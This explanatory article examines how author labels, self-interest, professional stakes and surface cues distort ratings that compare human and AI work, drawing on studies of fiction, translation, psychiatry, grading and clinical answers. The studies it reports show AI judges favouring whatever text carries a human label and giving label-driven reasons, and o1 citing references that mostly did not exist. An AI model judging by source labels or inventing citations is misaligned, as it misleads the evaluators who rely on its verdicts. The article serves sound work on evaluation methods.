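# How self-interest and unblinded rating distort human versus AI quality comparisons

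## What can bias a comparison of human and AI work?

In a quality comparison between human and AI work, people judge something a person made against something an AI system made for the same task. Researchers and AI developers rely on these comparisons when a task has no answer key, as with a translation, an advertisement or a short story, which can succeed or fail in many ways. The verdict depends on the reader as well as the work. Readers may score the same two texts differently if they know which one came from a machine, wrote one of them, or make a living from that kind of work.

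### How a comparison is made

A *rater* scores or ranks pieces of work. The rater is a person or, in some studies, a language model, called an *AI judge*. Raters compare the AI work with a *human baseline*, which is work by people on the same tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework for testing the cognitive abilities of AI systems, asks that these people have the same instructions, response format and tools as the AI system. It proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education.

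*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a test built at OpenAI that covers professional work in 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned work from their own jobs into tasks, each with a request, often some reference files, and a finished deliverable such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. AI models received the same request and files. Other professionals from the same occupation then ranked the unlabeled deliverables, and each comparison took them more than an hour on average. Hiding from raters who or what produced each piece of work is called *blinding*.

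The choice of human baseline can decide the result of a comparison. Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020), in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, ordered a second professional translation of a set of Chinese news articles and asked professional translators to compare it with the first. Judging whole articles for accuracy, the raters preferred the first version in 64% of comparisons and the second in 27%. They also preferred the first version to a 2018 machine translation on accuracy, but showed no statistically significant preference between the machine translation and the second version.

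Raters either give each piece a score, say from 1 to 7, or rank the pieces. Läubli and colleagues note that in translation research, raters agree with one another more when they rank than when they use a rating scale. But a ranking doesn't measure how much better one piece is than another.

### Win rates and odds ratios

A *win rate* is the share of head-to-head comparisons in which raters prefer one side's work. It depends on how the analyst treats ties. In a study by Läubli and colleagues, professional translators judging single sentences for accuracy preferred the machine's version in 49.5% of comparisons and the human version in 41.4%, and called the rest ties. The machine's win rate is 49.5% if ties count as losses, 54.5% if the analyst drops them, and nearly 59% if they count as wins. The headline figure in Patwardhan and colleagues, 47.6% for Claude Opus 4.1, the strongest model they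 tested, counts both the deliverables that graders thought better than the human one and those they thought equally good.

Many papers report odds ratios instead. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a 75% chance means odds of 3. An odds ratio divides one odds by another, so interpreting it requires knowing which two odds were used. A value of 1 means no difference. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), blinded readers chose between two short literary excerpts in the style of a well-known author, one by a trained writer and one by an AI model. In one condition, expert readers favoured the AI's imitation of style with an odds ratio of 8.16. The AI's estimated win rate was 74%, not the 89% that 8.16 would mean as plain odds, because the ratio divides the odds of choosing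 the AI text (0.74/0.26, or about 2.8) by the odds of choosing the human one (0.26/0.74, or about 0.35).

Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, report that human raters' odds of choosing an AI text were 1.75 times as high when it carried a human label as when it carried an AI label. This odds ratio measures the effect of the label, not which text was better.

### An additive account

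A piece of bookkeeping keeps the possible distortions apart. Take the rating of the human work, subtract the rating of the AI work, and treat the result as a sum:

*observed difference = quality difference + label effect + own-work effect + stake effect + surface-cue effect*

The *quality difference* is the gap between human and AI work that a well-informed rater with no interest in the outcome would report. The *label effect* is the change in a rating of the same work when the rater is told that a human or an AI made it. The *own-work effect* is the extra credit raters give to work because they made it. A *professional stake* is a rater's interest in the result through income, career or standing. Raters can have one even when none of the work is their own, as when a translator judges a colleague's translation against a machine's.

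Surface cues are features like length, formatting and phrasing. They can affect a score directly, as when a rater mistakes length for thoroughness. They can also reveal the source, which defeats blinding even when everyone follows the protocol (*de facto unblinding*). Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from filenames but warned that graders might still have guessed the source, because OpenAI outputs often contained em dashes, Claude outputs were frequently in the first person, and Grok outputs occasionally mentioned Grok by name. Whether a feature is a surface cue or part of the quality depends on the task. Tidy formatting adds little to a proof, but it is part of what a client pays for in a slide deck.

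Psychometricians, who study measurement in testing, have long split ratings into parts in much this way. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, applied one of their standard tools, the many-facet Rasch model, to ratings of news summaries:

*log-odds of the higher grade = quality of the summary − difficulty of the criterion − severity of the rater − threshold for that grade*

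The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds that a rater gives a certain grade rather than the one just below it. It is higher for a better summary and lower for a demanding criterion, a harsh rater or a grade the rater seldom gives. One AI model led the others on raw averages, but after the correction, two other models ranked above all the rest and above the human-written reference summaries.

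A harsh rater who scores both pieces takes roughly the same amount off each, so the harshness has little effect on the difference between the scores. But a human label, the rater's authorship of one piece, or a stake in the result does change the difference, because it favors only one side.

The terms may also interact. For example, a human label could matter more to a rater whose income depends on the answer, and the two effects together would then exceed the sum of each alone. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) used the same family of models to study how AI systems rate hate speech, and added terms for particular pairings of rater and question because a rater can be strict on one question and mild on another. Effects that add up in log-odds do not add up in percentages. Doubling the odds raises a win rate of 50% to 67%, but a win rate of 95% only to 97%.

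### A worked example

Suppose an AI system and a human writer each produce a report, and that on merit the AI report deserves 7.0 out of 10 and the human report 6.5. In this example, labeling a report as human-written raises its score by 0.6, labeling it as AI-written has no effect, and writers add 0.5 when they rate their own work. Stakes and surface cues are assumed to have no effect.

The writer now rates both reports with the labels showing. The AI report gets 7.0. The human report gets 6.5, plus 0.6 for its label and 0.5 for authorship, for a total of 7.6. The order reverses although neither text has changed. The human report would have led 7.1 to 7.0 with the label effect alone and tied at 7.0 with the authorship effect alone.

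These figures are invented, and real label effects can be much smaller. Zhang and Gosline (2023), in *Human favoritism, not AI aversion*, found the same pattern with advertising and campaign texts. Raters scored human work higher when it was labeled as human, and an AI label barely changed their ratings of AI work. But the human label raised satisfaction by only 0.09 points on a seven-point scale, too little for the human texts to be rated above the AI texts.

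### What each design isolates

The same two reports get different scores under different designs. In the table an "independent" rater is one who wrote neither report.

| Design | Human report | AI report | Human minus AI | What the difference contains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind, independent rater | 6.5 | 7.0 | −0.5 | Quality |
| True labels, independent rater | 7.1 | 7.0 | +0.1 | Quality plus label |
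| Swapped labels, independent rater | 6.5 | 7.6 | −1.1 | Quality minus label |
| True labels, author as rater | 7.6 | 7.0 | +0.6 | Quality plus label plus own work |

Independent raters who don't know the source give the best estimate of the quality difference, provided that surface cues neither sway them nor reveal the source. Adding a second group who see true labels makes it possible to measure the label effect, which is the labeled gap minus the blind gap. For example, if the gap (human score minus AI score) is −0.5 for blind raters and +0.1 for those who see labels, the label effect is 0.6. Zhang and Gosline used this design, so they didn't have to deceive anyone. Because the human label appears only on human work, the design can't show whether that label would raise ratings of AI text as much.

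A *swapped-label design* gives some work a false source label so that researchers can separate the effect of the label from the quality of the work. The label effect raises ratings of the human work when labels are true, and raises ratings of the AI work by the same amount when they are swapped. Averaging the human-minus-AI differences from the two conditions cancels the label effect and leaves the difference in quality: (+0.1 − 1.1)/2 = −0.5. Half the distance between them gives the label effect: (0.1 + 1.1)/2 = 0.6.

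Haverals and Martin ran all three versions with 556 people, each of whom saw only one. The raters compared passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that retells one anecdote in 99 styles, with versions by OpenAI's GPT-4. They chose the AI passage 55.3% of the time when blind, 47.8% under true labels and 61.5% under swapped labels. The average of the two labelled figures is 54.7%, close to the blind result, as the additive account predicts. The 13.7-point gap between the labelled figures includes the label's effect twice, because true labels lowered the AI passage's share and swapped labels raised it.

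A blind group also shows whether a label effect comes from the human label raising scores, the AI label lowering them, or both. The group has to be truly blind, though. *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues, 2024) used the same three conditions for rephrased paragraphs, news summaries and persuasive texts, but asked its unlabelled group to guess which text was human before choosing the better one. This made raters think about authorship just before they judged quality, which a blind group is meant to prevent.

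False labels work only if raters notice and believe them. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) told participants that relationship advice came from people or from AI, or told them nothing, regardless of its true source. They excluded 288 of 931 participants who could not correctly recall their instructions. Among the rest, they found no reliable sign that the label affected ratings of human and AI advice differently. A label may also convey more than the source of a text. In Haverals and Martin, the human passages bore Queneau's name, which carries some literary prestige. The researchers repeated the test with neutral wording and got a similar result, but only with AI judges.

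Hiding the labels does little to stop writers favouring their own work, because they recognise their own texts. The remedy is to have different people write and judge. To measure the bias, researchers can compare authors' ratings of their own work with other people's ratings of the same work. An author's preference for their own work is not enough to show bias, because the work may deserve the high rating.

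In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten AI models each picked sets of story ingredients and then scored everyone's sets without labels showing who had picked them. Kimi K2.6 scored its own sets 1.09 points higher than the others on a seven-point scale, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's sets among the best. Among the judges that could tell good sets from bad, the apparent preference for their own work disappeared once the researchers accounted for the quality of the sets and how severely each judge scored.

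Bias from a professional stake in the result is the hardest to isolate. The expert readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues had also written the human excerpts, but they never judged their own. That rules out bias toward their own work, but they still had a stake because a win for the AI would count against their profession. Blinding keeps a stake from favouring one side, but only while raters cannot tell human work from AI work. Measuring the effect of a stake would require raters of equal skill who differ in what they stand to lose.

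### When experts prefer the human work

Experts who prefer the human work may be right rather than biased. In 2018 a research team reported that its Chinese-to-English system matched professional translators, based on ratings by bilingual crowd workers. Läubli and colleagues had two professional translators and three language-technology researchers judge the same translations without knowing which were human. The professionals significantly preferred the human version. The researchers also favored it, but not by a statistically significant margin.

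A separate check supports the professionals. One of the paper's bilingual co-authors, without knowing which translations were the machine's, checked 150 sentences and found at least one error in 118 of the machine's and 81 of the human translator's. Some errors could be seen only in context. The machine gave one Hong Kong festival two different names in consecutive sentences, and a rater who saw only the second, with its "2016 Python Cultural Festival", would have had little reason to object. The test was small and the systems have long been surpassed, so it doesn't show how well AI translates now. It does show that expert and lay raters can disagree because the experts notice more errors.

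In fiction, too, lay readers and experts focus on different things. Lay judges in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) mostly mentioned flow, organisation and clarity, while experts discussed narrative voice, imagery and syntax. Experts also tend to agree with one another more than lay readers do, but this is weak evidence that their judgments are better, because a shared prejudice could also make them agree.

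Bias is harder to identify in comparisons of literary work than of translation because a flaw in the writing can also reveal that a machine wrote it. In a study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, expert readers strongly preferred human excerpts to those from ordinary prompted models, but moderately preferred the AI's writing once the researchers had trained a model on each author's complete works. The training had removed clichés, which an expert might dislike as bad writing or recognise as a sign of AI.

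Asking raters afterwards who they think wrote a piece does not show whether that belief biased their ratings. In *Beauty Is Human* (2026), each extra point readers gave a poem on a seven-point scale raised the chance that they later called it human by 11.5 percentage points, whether or not a human had written it. Raters who say a machine wrote a piece may therefore have disliked it first. A better test is to have experts name the faults they object to, then have someone who does not know the source of each text look for those faults in both the human and AI texts.

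## How much does a label alone change a rating?

The most direct way to measure a label effect is to give people identical texts and change only the stated author. Most of these experiments recruit members of the public online who have no professional stake in the answer, and most use short pieces of creative writing.

### One story, two labels

Raj, Berg and Seamans (2026), in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, ran 16 of these experiments with 27,491 participants. They preregistered every one, filing their plan before collecting the data. In a typical experiment, each participant read one poem or piece of prose that ChatGPT had written. The researchers told some participants that ChatGPT was the author and others that a person was, usually "a participant in a prior study". Participants then rated the text's quality, its creativity and their enjoyment of it on a seven-point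 scale. In later experiments, they instead rated how appealing they found it.

Naming AI as the author lowered ratings by an average of 6.2%, according to *Lit bots beware*, a University of Michigan summary of the research. That would turn a rating of 5.0 into about 4.7, which is a smaller gap than the usual disagreement between two readers. But adding readers only averages out random disagreements, not a shift in one direction, so a larger panel doesn't make a labelled comparison fairer.

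Raj and colleagues spent much of the project trying to "break" the effect, as Raj put it in an interview for Dolan's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (2026). They compared poetry with prose, first-person with third-person narration, and human characters with animals, aliens and robots. They asked some readers to judge the text as art and others to judge its objective quality and coherence. In some experiments, readers started with an article about AI's impressive emotional or cognitive abilities, and in others the AI author had a name, a gender and a picture. None of this reliably reduced the penalty.

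A few of these changes seemed to affect the penalty in one experiment but not in later ones. Alien characters shrank the penalty in one experiment, but not when the researchers repeated it with revised stories. Humanising the AI enlarged the penalty in another experiment and made no difference in the next two. The penalty also did not appear on every measure. In one experiment with 2,755 readers, the AI label reliably lowered ratings of enjoyment but not of creativity or quality. The average over all 16 experiments is therefore a better guide than any one of them.

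In the last experiment, readers rated five prize-winning stories by human writers, from competitions held between 2018 and 2022. Labeling the stories as AI-written lowered their appeal rating by 0.39 points, and labeling them as written by a person using AI lowered it by the same amount. Because humans wrote all five stories, the label can't have lowered the ratings merely by helping readers notice real weaknesses in ChatGPT's prose.

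These experiments can't show whether people or AI write better stories, because the text never varied within a comparison. Other researchers have varied both the true author and the stated one. Haoran Chu, a professor of public relations, and a co-author found that people rated stories poorly if they believed AI had written them, whoever the real author was. ChatGPT's stories were nearly as good as the human ones at the time, according to the University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024).

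Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University found a similar label effect in an experiment where AI stories scored higher than human ones. *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, three by human writers and three by ChatGPT, and that some of the labels were false. The AI stories scored 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers' tastes* (2026). Yet readers gave higher ratings to stories they believed a person had written, whether or not this was true.

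In two follow-up experiments with 905 people, readers tried to pick the human story out of a pair. They succeeded about 40% of the time in one experiment and 52% in the other, so they had little besides the label to identify the author. The 6% lead in quality is about the size of the average label effect in Raj and colleagues' experiments. The two figures come from different stories and readers, but they suggest that accurate labels could hide a lead of that size.

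### Two passages with opposite labels

Haverals and Martin compared human and AI writing side by side, as capability evaluations often do. The human passages were 30 exercises, in English translation, from Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one anecdote in many styles. They included a science fiction version, a sonnet and one in Cockney dialect. For each exercise, Haverals and Martin gave GPT-4 the plainest telling of the anecdote and a short instruction to rewrite it in that exercise's style. Each participant saw five pairs, in random order, and picked the passage in each pair that better matched the style. Thirteen AI models did the same task.

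| Labels shown | People choosing the AI passage | AI judges choosing the AI passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| True | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

People had a small but statistically significant preference for GPT-4's passages when there were no labels, but with true labels their choices were not significantly different from an even split. That 7.5-percentage-point shift is the distortion in an ordinary labelled comparison. The 13.7-point gap between true and swapped labels overstates it.

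Labels affected the AI judges much more than people. The AI judges were evenly split without labels, but true labels took away almost 20 points and swapped labels added almost 15. The effect was larger in all thirteen models than in people, but it varied widely, from smallest in Llama 4 Maverick to largest in the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The models' stated reasons for their choices also changed with the labels. The human Cockney passage spells out the accent phonetically, while GPT-4's relies on slang words such as "geezer". With true labels, the models chose GPT-4's passage in 9 of 39 runs and praised the human passage's phonetic spelling. With swapped labels, they chose GPT-4's passage in 35 of 39 runs, and Claude Sonnet 4 described the human passage as "nearly incomprehensible". People's choices moved by only about 12 points on this exercise.

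Haverals and Martin then had 14 models judge passages written by all 14, which produced 17,596 judgments. The AI passage won 54.5% of the time without labels, 39.9% with true labels and 65.7% with swapped labels. When the same model judged the same pair under true and swapped labels, it changed its choice in 32.5% of cases. Some of those changes would have happened anyway, because models in the first experiment did not always repeat their choices even when nothing had changed, but random changes would not favour the human label so regularly.

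One exercise was a lipogram, a text that leaves out a chosen letter, so anyone could check whether it followed the rule. The letter was *e*, and GPT-4's version contained nine *e*'s. The AI judges chose that version in 11 of 38 runs when it was correctly labeled and in 23 of 36 when it was labeled as human-written. Among people, 12 of 31 chose it under the correct label and 6 of 33 under the human label. The groups are small, but the human readers showed no sign of excusing a plain error because they thought a person had made it.

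The preference extends beyond literary style. Zhu and colleagues also found that people favoured whichever text carried the human label, in material that included news summaries and persuasive texts.

### A penalty for AI or a bonus for people?

The two largest bodies of evidence don't show whether people mark AI work down or human work up. All 16 experiments by Raj and colleagues compared an AI label with a human label and had no unlabelled group, so the "penalty" they found could equally be a bonus for work that people believe is human. Haverals and Martin had an unlabelled group, but their raters chose between two passages with opposite labels, so every vote for one was also a vote against the other. To separate the two explanations, a study would need to have people rate one text at a time, with some of them seeing no label.

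Zhang and Gosline used such a design for advertising and campaign texts, with 1,203 raters who each saw texts from only one type of author. The human label had a small effect on satisfaction but a larger one on how much raters said they would pay, up to $1,000, if they needed the text for their own product or campaign. Without labels, the typical answer (the geometric mean) was about $100 for a human expert's text and $125 for GPT-4's. The human label raised the amount for human texts by about 20%, closing most of that gap. The AI label changed the amount for AI texts by about 1%.

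The label may have raised ratings by signaling competence, since the human writers came from a leading consulting firm. To check this, the researchers told another group about the writers' credentials and about GPT-4, but not who had written which text. This did not raise the ratings. People raised their ratings of the human texts only when they knew that humans had written those particular texts.

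The finding that an AI label does no harm is less secure. Zhang and Gosline estimated that the AI label lowered satisfaction by 0.05 points, with a margin of error running from a drop of roughly 0.16 to a rise of roughly 0.05. The penalty for AI could therefore be as large as the 0.09-point bonus for humans.

Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic*, found a much larger bonus for the human label when the work was bad. They asked 505 people to rate the logic of reader comments on news articles. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as a hasty generalisation or a false choice. Each participant saw 32 comments, either all with the same label or all without one. On a five-point scale, the fallacious comments averaged 2.40 without a label, 2.53 with an AI label and 3.35 with a human label. The sound comments scored about 3.8 whatever the label.

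A fallacy lowered a comment's rating by about 1.4 points without a label, but by only about half a point with a human label. People who saw labels that put a human first also finished in about 25 minutes instead of 28, which fits the researchers' suggestion that they read less critically. The label helped only bad work here, whereas in the previous section's additive account it adds the same amount to good and bad work. If the same pattern holds for professional work, a human label would raise the rating of a human baseline most when that baseline is weak.

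These readers were more forgiving than those who judged the lipogram. A careful look is enough to spot a forbidden letter, but finding the fault in an argument takes thought, which readers may skip if they trust the writer. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also judged the comments, and gave them much the same scores under every label. The label may have mattered less to them than to the models that judged Queneau because they were mostly newer, or because they scored one comment at a time instead of choosing between two texts with opposite labels.

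In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) tested human and AI author labels on short fiction. The 254 readers in their analysis each read one of two 200-word stories by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The author line named either "J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer" or Claude, or was missing. The average of four ratings was 4.72 out of 7 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 without a label. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

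The three experiments can be put on the same footing by subtracting the unlabelled rating from each labelled one:

| Experiment | Scale | Effect of human label | Effect of AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nahar and colleagues, fallacious comments | 1–5 | +0.95 | +0.13 |
| Zhang and Gosline, satisfaction with texts | 1–7 | +0.09 | −0.05 |
| Todasco and Cesare, short stories | 1–7 | +0.35 | +0.15 |

The AI label did not clearly lower ratings in any of these experiments, so the evidence leans towards the human label raising them. However, the effect of an AI label also depends on what readers assume about unlabelled text. If they already suspect that AI wrote it, the label adds no information and will seem harmless. Todasco and Cesare asked readers to guess how long their story had taken to write. The typical guess was 148 minutes with the human label, 75 without a label and 6 with the AI label.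 Most readers of the unlabelled stories therefore seem to have assumed a human writer, which makes the mild effect of the AI label more convincing in that experiment.

When raters see true labels, a bonus for the human work has the same effect on the rating gap as an equal penalty for the AI work. The effects differ when an evaluator hides only some of the labels. If the bonus causes most of the bias, hiding the AI's name but leaving the human author's name in place would preserve most of that bias.

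The evidence on mixed authorship is less consistent. In Raj and colleagues' experiments, readers treated a person who had used AI much like an AI author. In Zhang and Gosline, the higher ratings for human experts disappeared when raters learned that the expert had worked from a GPT-4 draft. But in Nahar and colleagues, fallacious comments by a "human with AI assistance" scored 3.37, as high as those with a purely human label. Those participants mostly took the phrase to mean a person's ideas with some polish from AI. Readers may forgive AI help with the wording of an opinion more easily than help with a story, because wording is a large part of writing a story.

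### When a label changes little

Todasco and Cesare's result is the main evidence against a general label effect in fiction, but their experiment was too small to reliably detect an effect of typical size. Ratings were 0.20 points lower under the AI label than under the human label. Given the spread of the ratings, the data are compatible with anything from a 0.24-point advantage for the AI label to a 0.64-point disadvantage. A drop of 6.2%, the average in Raj and colleagues' experiments, would be about 0.3 points here, well inside that range. Todasco and Cesare had about 80 readers per label and would have needed roughly 800 to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.20 points. They acknowledge that their sample could detect only medium-sized effects, and that the true effect could be a small penalty, zero or a slight benefit.

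The average may also hide opposite reactions among readers. Readers with a low opinion of AI were less willing to recommend the story under the AI label than under the human one, while readers with a high opinion showed no such difference. Sears and Weisberg likewise found that people who viewed AI favourably gave higher ratings to stories labelled as AI-written. Panels of enthusiasts and sceptics could therefore produce different label effects from the same texts. General familiarity with AI seems to matter less, since Raj and colleagues found no consistent sign that it changed the penalty.

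Perceived effort alone is unlikely to account for much of the label effect. People often treat effort as a sign of quality, and readers who thought a story had taken longer to write did enjoy it more. But the AI label cut the typical guess of writing time to about a twentieth of the guess for stories labelled human, while barely changing the ratings. Raj and colleagues favour authenticity as the explanation, because the effect disappeared once they accounted for how authentic readers found the text. However, their readers rated authenticity in the same survey as everything else, so some may have called a story inauthentic because they disliked it.

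A lower rating doesn't always lead people to act differently. Abel and Johnson asked GPT-4 for a story in the style of the American author Jason Brown, then told half of their 654 participants that AI had written it and the other half that Brown had. Participants read the first half of the story, rated it, and said how much they would pay or work to read the rest. The AI label lowered the ratings, but Abel and Johnson found no difference in reading time or in willingness to pay or work, even among the 36% of participants who said they valued human writing more. In one of Raj and colleagues' experiments, people could give up a ten-cent bonus to read another text, and the AI label also made no significant difference to how many did.

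These behavioural measures are cruder than ratings, and ten cents is too little money to test much. They do suggest that part of the label effect is a change in the opinion people are willing to state. This is still a problem for evaluators, because quality comparisons record stated opinions.

### How much the effect varies

A meta-analysis combined 440 results from 72 articles, published between 2002 and 2023, on how consumers respond to AI compared with people. Responses to AI were less favourable by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, so the average response to AI would rank at about the 42nd percentile of responses to people. Many of the studies concern algorithms that give advice or make decisions, so the figure applies only loosely to ratings of finished work.

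The 95% confidence interval for this average runs from −0.29 to −0.14 and shows how precisely the average has been estimated. The 95% prediction interval runs from −1.20 to +0.78 and shows where the true effect in a new, similar study is likely to fall. More studies would narrow the confidence interval, but the prediction interval would stay wide because the true effect differs from one setting to another.

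At the low end of the prediction interval, the average response to AI would rank at about the 12th percentile of responses to people, and at the high end at about the 78th. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about a third of them favour AI. A finding of no label effect, or of one in AI's favour, can therefore be correct for the task and raters studied without contradicting the experiments that found a penalty. An evaluator also can't correct a labelled comparison by adding the average effect back to the AI's score, because that would correct too much or too little in many settings and move the score in the wrong direction in some.

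Responses to AI were 0.27 standard deviations less favourable than responses to humans when the human was an expert, but no less favourable when the human was a non-expert. People's evaluations of AI, as distinct from their feelings about it, were about half a standard deviation less favourable than their evaluations of humans in studies from before 2010, but no less favourable in studies from the 2020s. The average penalty for AI was 0.38 standard deviations in studies where each person responded to both a human and an AI, and 0.19 where each person responded to only one. These studies differ in other ways too, so the format may not be the cause. In professional comparisons, the human work usually comes from an expert and the same rater usually sees both pieces, and both features are linked to a larger penalty.

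## Do experts react to the label, and does blinding change their ratings?

Ordinary readers tend to rate a text higher when they think a person wrote it. Professionals might be harder to sway, because they know what good work in their field looks like, but they may also hold stronger views about AI. In two experiments, professionals received identical material under randomly assigned labels. The AI label lowered ratings in one and made professionals more likely to accept an error in the other.

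### Psychiatrists and clinical summaries

Maslej, Kloiber and colleagues (2023), in *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist*, recruited 83 psychiatrists in Canada, 58% of them residents still in specialist training. Each followed a hypothetical patient with depression through four visits. For each visit they read the full clinical note, then rated a short summary of it and a treatment recommendation. All participants saw the same summaries and recommendations, but the researchers told one group that AI had produced them and the other that the patient's own psychiatrist had written them. Two of the four summaries left out important details, and two of the recommendations went against clinical guidelines, including one to lower the dose of a drug that was working.

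| What the psychiatrists rated (1–5) | AI label | Psychiatrist label | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 3.07 | 3.48 | −0.41 |
| Correct recommendations | 3.13 | 3.61 | −0.48 |
| Incorrect recommendations | 1.75 | 1.86 | −0.11 |

Good summaries, which contained the right information, scored 0.65 points higher than poor ones. The label's effect on summary ratings was nearly two-thirds as large.

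The label made no statistically significant difference to ratings of incorrect recommendations. But a direct test of whether its effect differed between correct and incorrect recommendations gave a p-value of 0.079, above the usual 0.05 threshold, so the data are too weak to conclude that experts stop caring about the source once they spot a mistake. The label also lowered ratings of poor summaries about as much as ratings of good ones. Psychiatrists may find a bad prescription easier to recognise than a bad summary, since treatment guidelines are standard and opinions differ on what a summary should include.

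The label had a large effect when psychiatrists rated how useful a summary was or how confident they would feel using it, a smaller effect when they rated accuracy, and no significant effect when they rated whether the summary captured the important information. A rater has to go back to the full note to answer the last two questions. Maslej and colleagues suggest that this closer reading makes ratings depend less on a general impression of AI, although they did not design the experiment to test that.

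The experiment had no unlabelled group, so it can't separate a penalty for AI from a bonus for psychiatrists. The human label also implied that the writer had met the patient, which is a sensible reason to trust the summary more. Reluctance to criticise a colleague could also explain the label's effect, but residents would presumably feel this more than senior doctors, and the label affected both groups about equally.

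Maslej and colleagues expected the AI label to raise ratings because doctors in earlier interviews had spoken well of such tools. Most participants in their study knew little about AI methods, and attitudes may have changed since 2023. But more familiarity with AI would not necessarily raise ratings, since among psychiatrists who saw the AI label, those who knew more about AI rated the summaries lower.

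### Teachers and wrong marks

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, measured what experts did with an AI's judgement as well as what they thought of it. They showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's five answers and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, supposedly from either a colleague or an AI grading system. The suggested mark was always wrong. A checklist showed which answers were correct, so teachers could work out that the fair mark was 8 in one version and 2 in the other. The teachers then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one.

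When the suggested mark was too harsh, teachers' final marks were on average 1.38 points from the fair mark under the human label and 1.58 points under the AI label, both about half the original three-point error. Adjusting for the teachers' subject, county and personal characteristics widens the difference between the labels to 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50). The paper's headline figure, a 22% larger error under the AI label, comes from this adjusted estimate. The raw averages differ by 14%.

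When the suggested mark was too generous, the average distance was 1.93 points under the human label and 1.81 under the AI label, a difference that was not significant. The confidence interval for that difference is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. However, an analysis of both versions together found that the label mattered more for harsh marks.

The teachers deferred to the AI's harsh marks even though they rated it as less able and less fair than a human colleague. "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant," Megalokonomou said in an interview for Dolan's *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (2026). Anyone who predicted the result from a survey of the teachers' opinions would have been wrong.

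Goulas and colleagues think harshness made the AI seem competent. In their statistical analysis, perceived ability accounts for most of the label's effect on harsh marks. But teachers rated the grader's ability after choosing their own mark, so that choice may have shaped the rating. They also rated the human grader as more able in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they deferred to the AI because it seemed more able.

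Maslej and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which doctors received diagnostic advice, some of it wrong, under an AI or a human label. Almost a third of the radiologists always followed the wrong advice, whether it was labeled as AI or human.

Psychiatrists in one label experiment scored a piece of work, as raters do in a quality comparison. Teachers in the other saw someone else's score while choosing their own. The teachers' result applies most directly when an evaluator shows human graders an AI judge's scores and asks them to correct any mistakes. Graders may correct the judge's generous scores but leave too many of its harsh ones unchanged.

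### A comparison that found no difference

Another approach is to have the same experts rate work with and without knowing its source. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues (2026) did something close to this with five physicians at an Israeli hospital. The physicians rated 75 AI answers to difficult clinical questions while knowing the source, and 75 without knowing it. The median rating was 4 out of 5 in both cases (p = 0.90 for the difference).

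A p-value of 0.90 means that if there were no real difference, random variation would produce a gap at least this large about 90% of the time. It does not mean there is a 90% chance that blinding has no effect. The result is uninformative because the study changed more than the blinding and had too little data to detect a realistic effect.

| | Unblinded stage | Blinded stage |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical questions | 25 | 25 different ones |
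| Who operated the AI models | The physicians | Researchers |
| Presentation | Unedited output | Similar layout, length and style |
| Human-written answers | None | 25 |

In the unblinded stage, each physician brought five real cases and put them to three models: GPT-4o, o1 and OpenEvidence, a medical AI tool. The physicians could ask up to ten questions per case, decided when to stop, and then rated the final answer. In the blinded stage, the physicians sent new cases to researchers, who ran the same models and also wrote one answer per case by hand.

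A physician who steers the conversation can ask for whatever is missing and may feel some ownership of the result. Ben Shitrit and colleagues had predicted that physicians would prefer answers they had obtained themselves. If running the model added 0.3 points to a rating and knowing that the answer came from AI subtracted 0.3, the two stages would get the same ratings even though both effects were real. Easier questions or tidier formatting in one stage could hide a label effect in the same way.

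The blinding was also weak, because the physicians knew that one of the four answers to each question came from a person and could assume that any answer was probably AI-generated. They never rated human answers with the source visible, so the study can't show whether blinding changes the gap between human and AI work, which is the figure that matters in a comparison.

Ben Shitrit and colleagues calculated that their sample gave them an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.52 points on the five-point scale if ratings had a standard deviation of 1, or 0.26 points if the standard deviation was 0.5. With a standard deviation of 1, they would have missed an effect as large as the psychiatrists' 0.41 points about 40% of the time.

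Even that is optimistic, because the 75 ratings in each stage came from only five people, and each set of three concerned the same case. Ratings by the same person tend to be similar, so these 75 contain less information than ratings from 75 people would. Five physicians are also too few to represent a profession. If three of them disliked AI and two liked it, their reactions to the source could largely cancel out.

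The study is more useful as a warning that blinding keeps raters from reacting to the label but doesn't make them check the work. About 65% of the references in o1's answers did not exist, yet this did not lower the physicians' satisfaction. Their ratings were only weakly related to the quality of the references, whether or not they knew where the answer came from.

### When unblinded doctors prefer the AI

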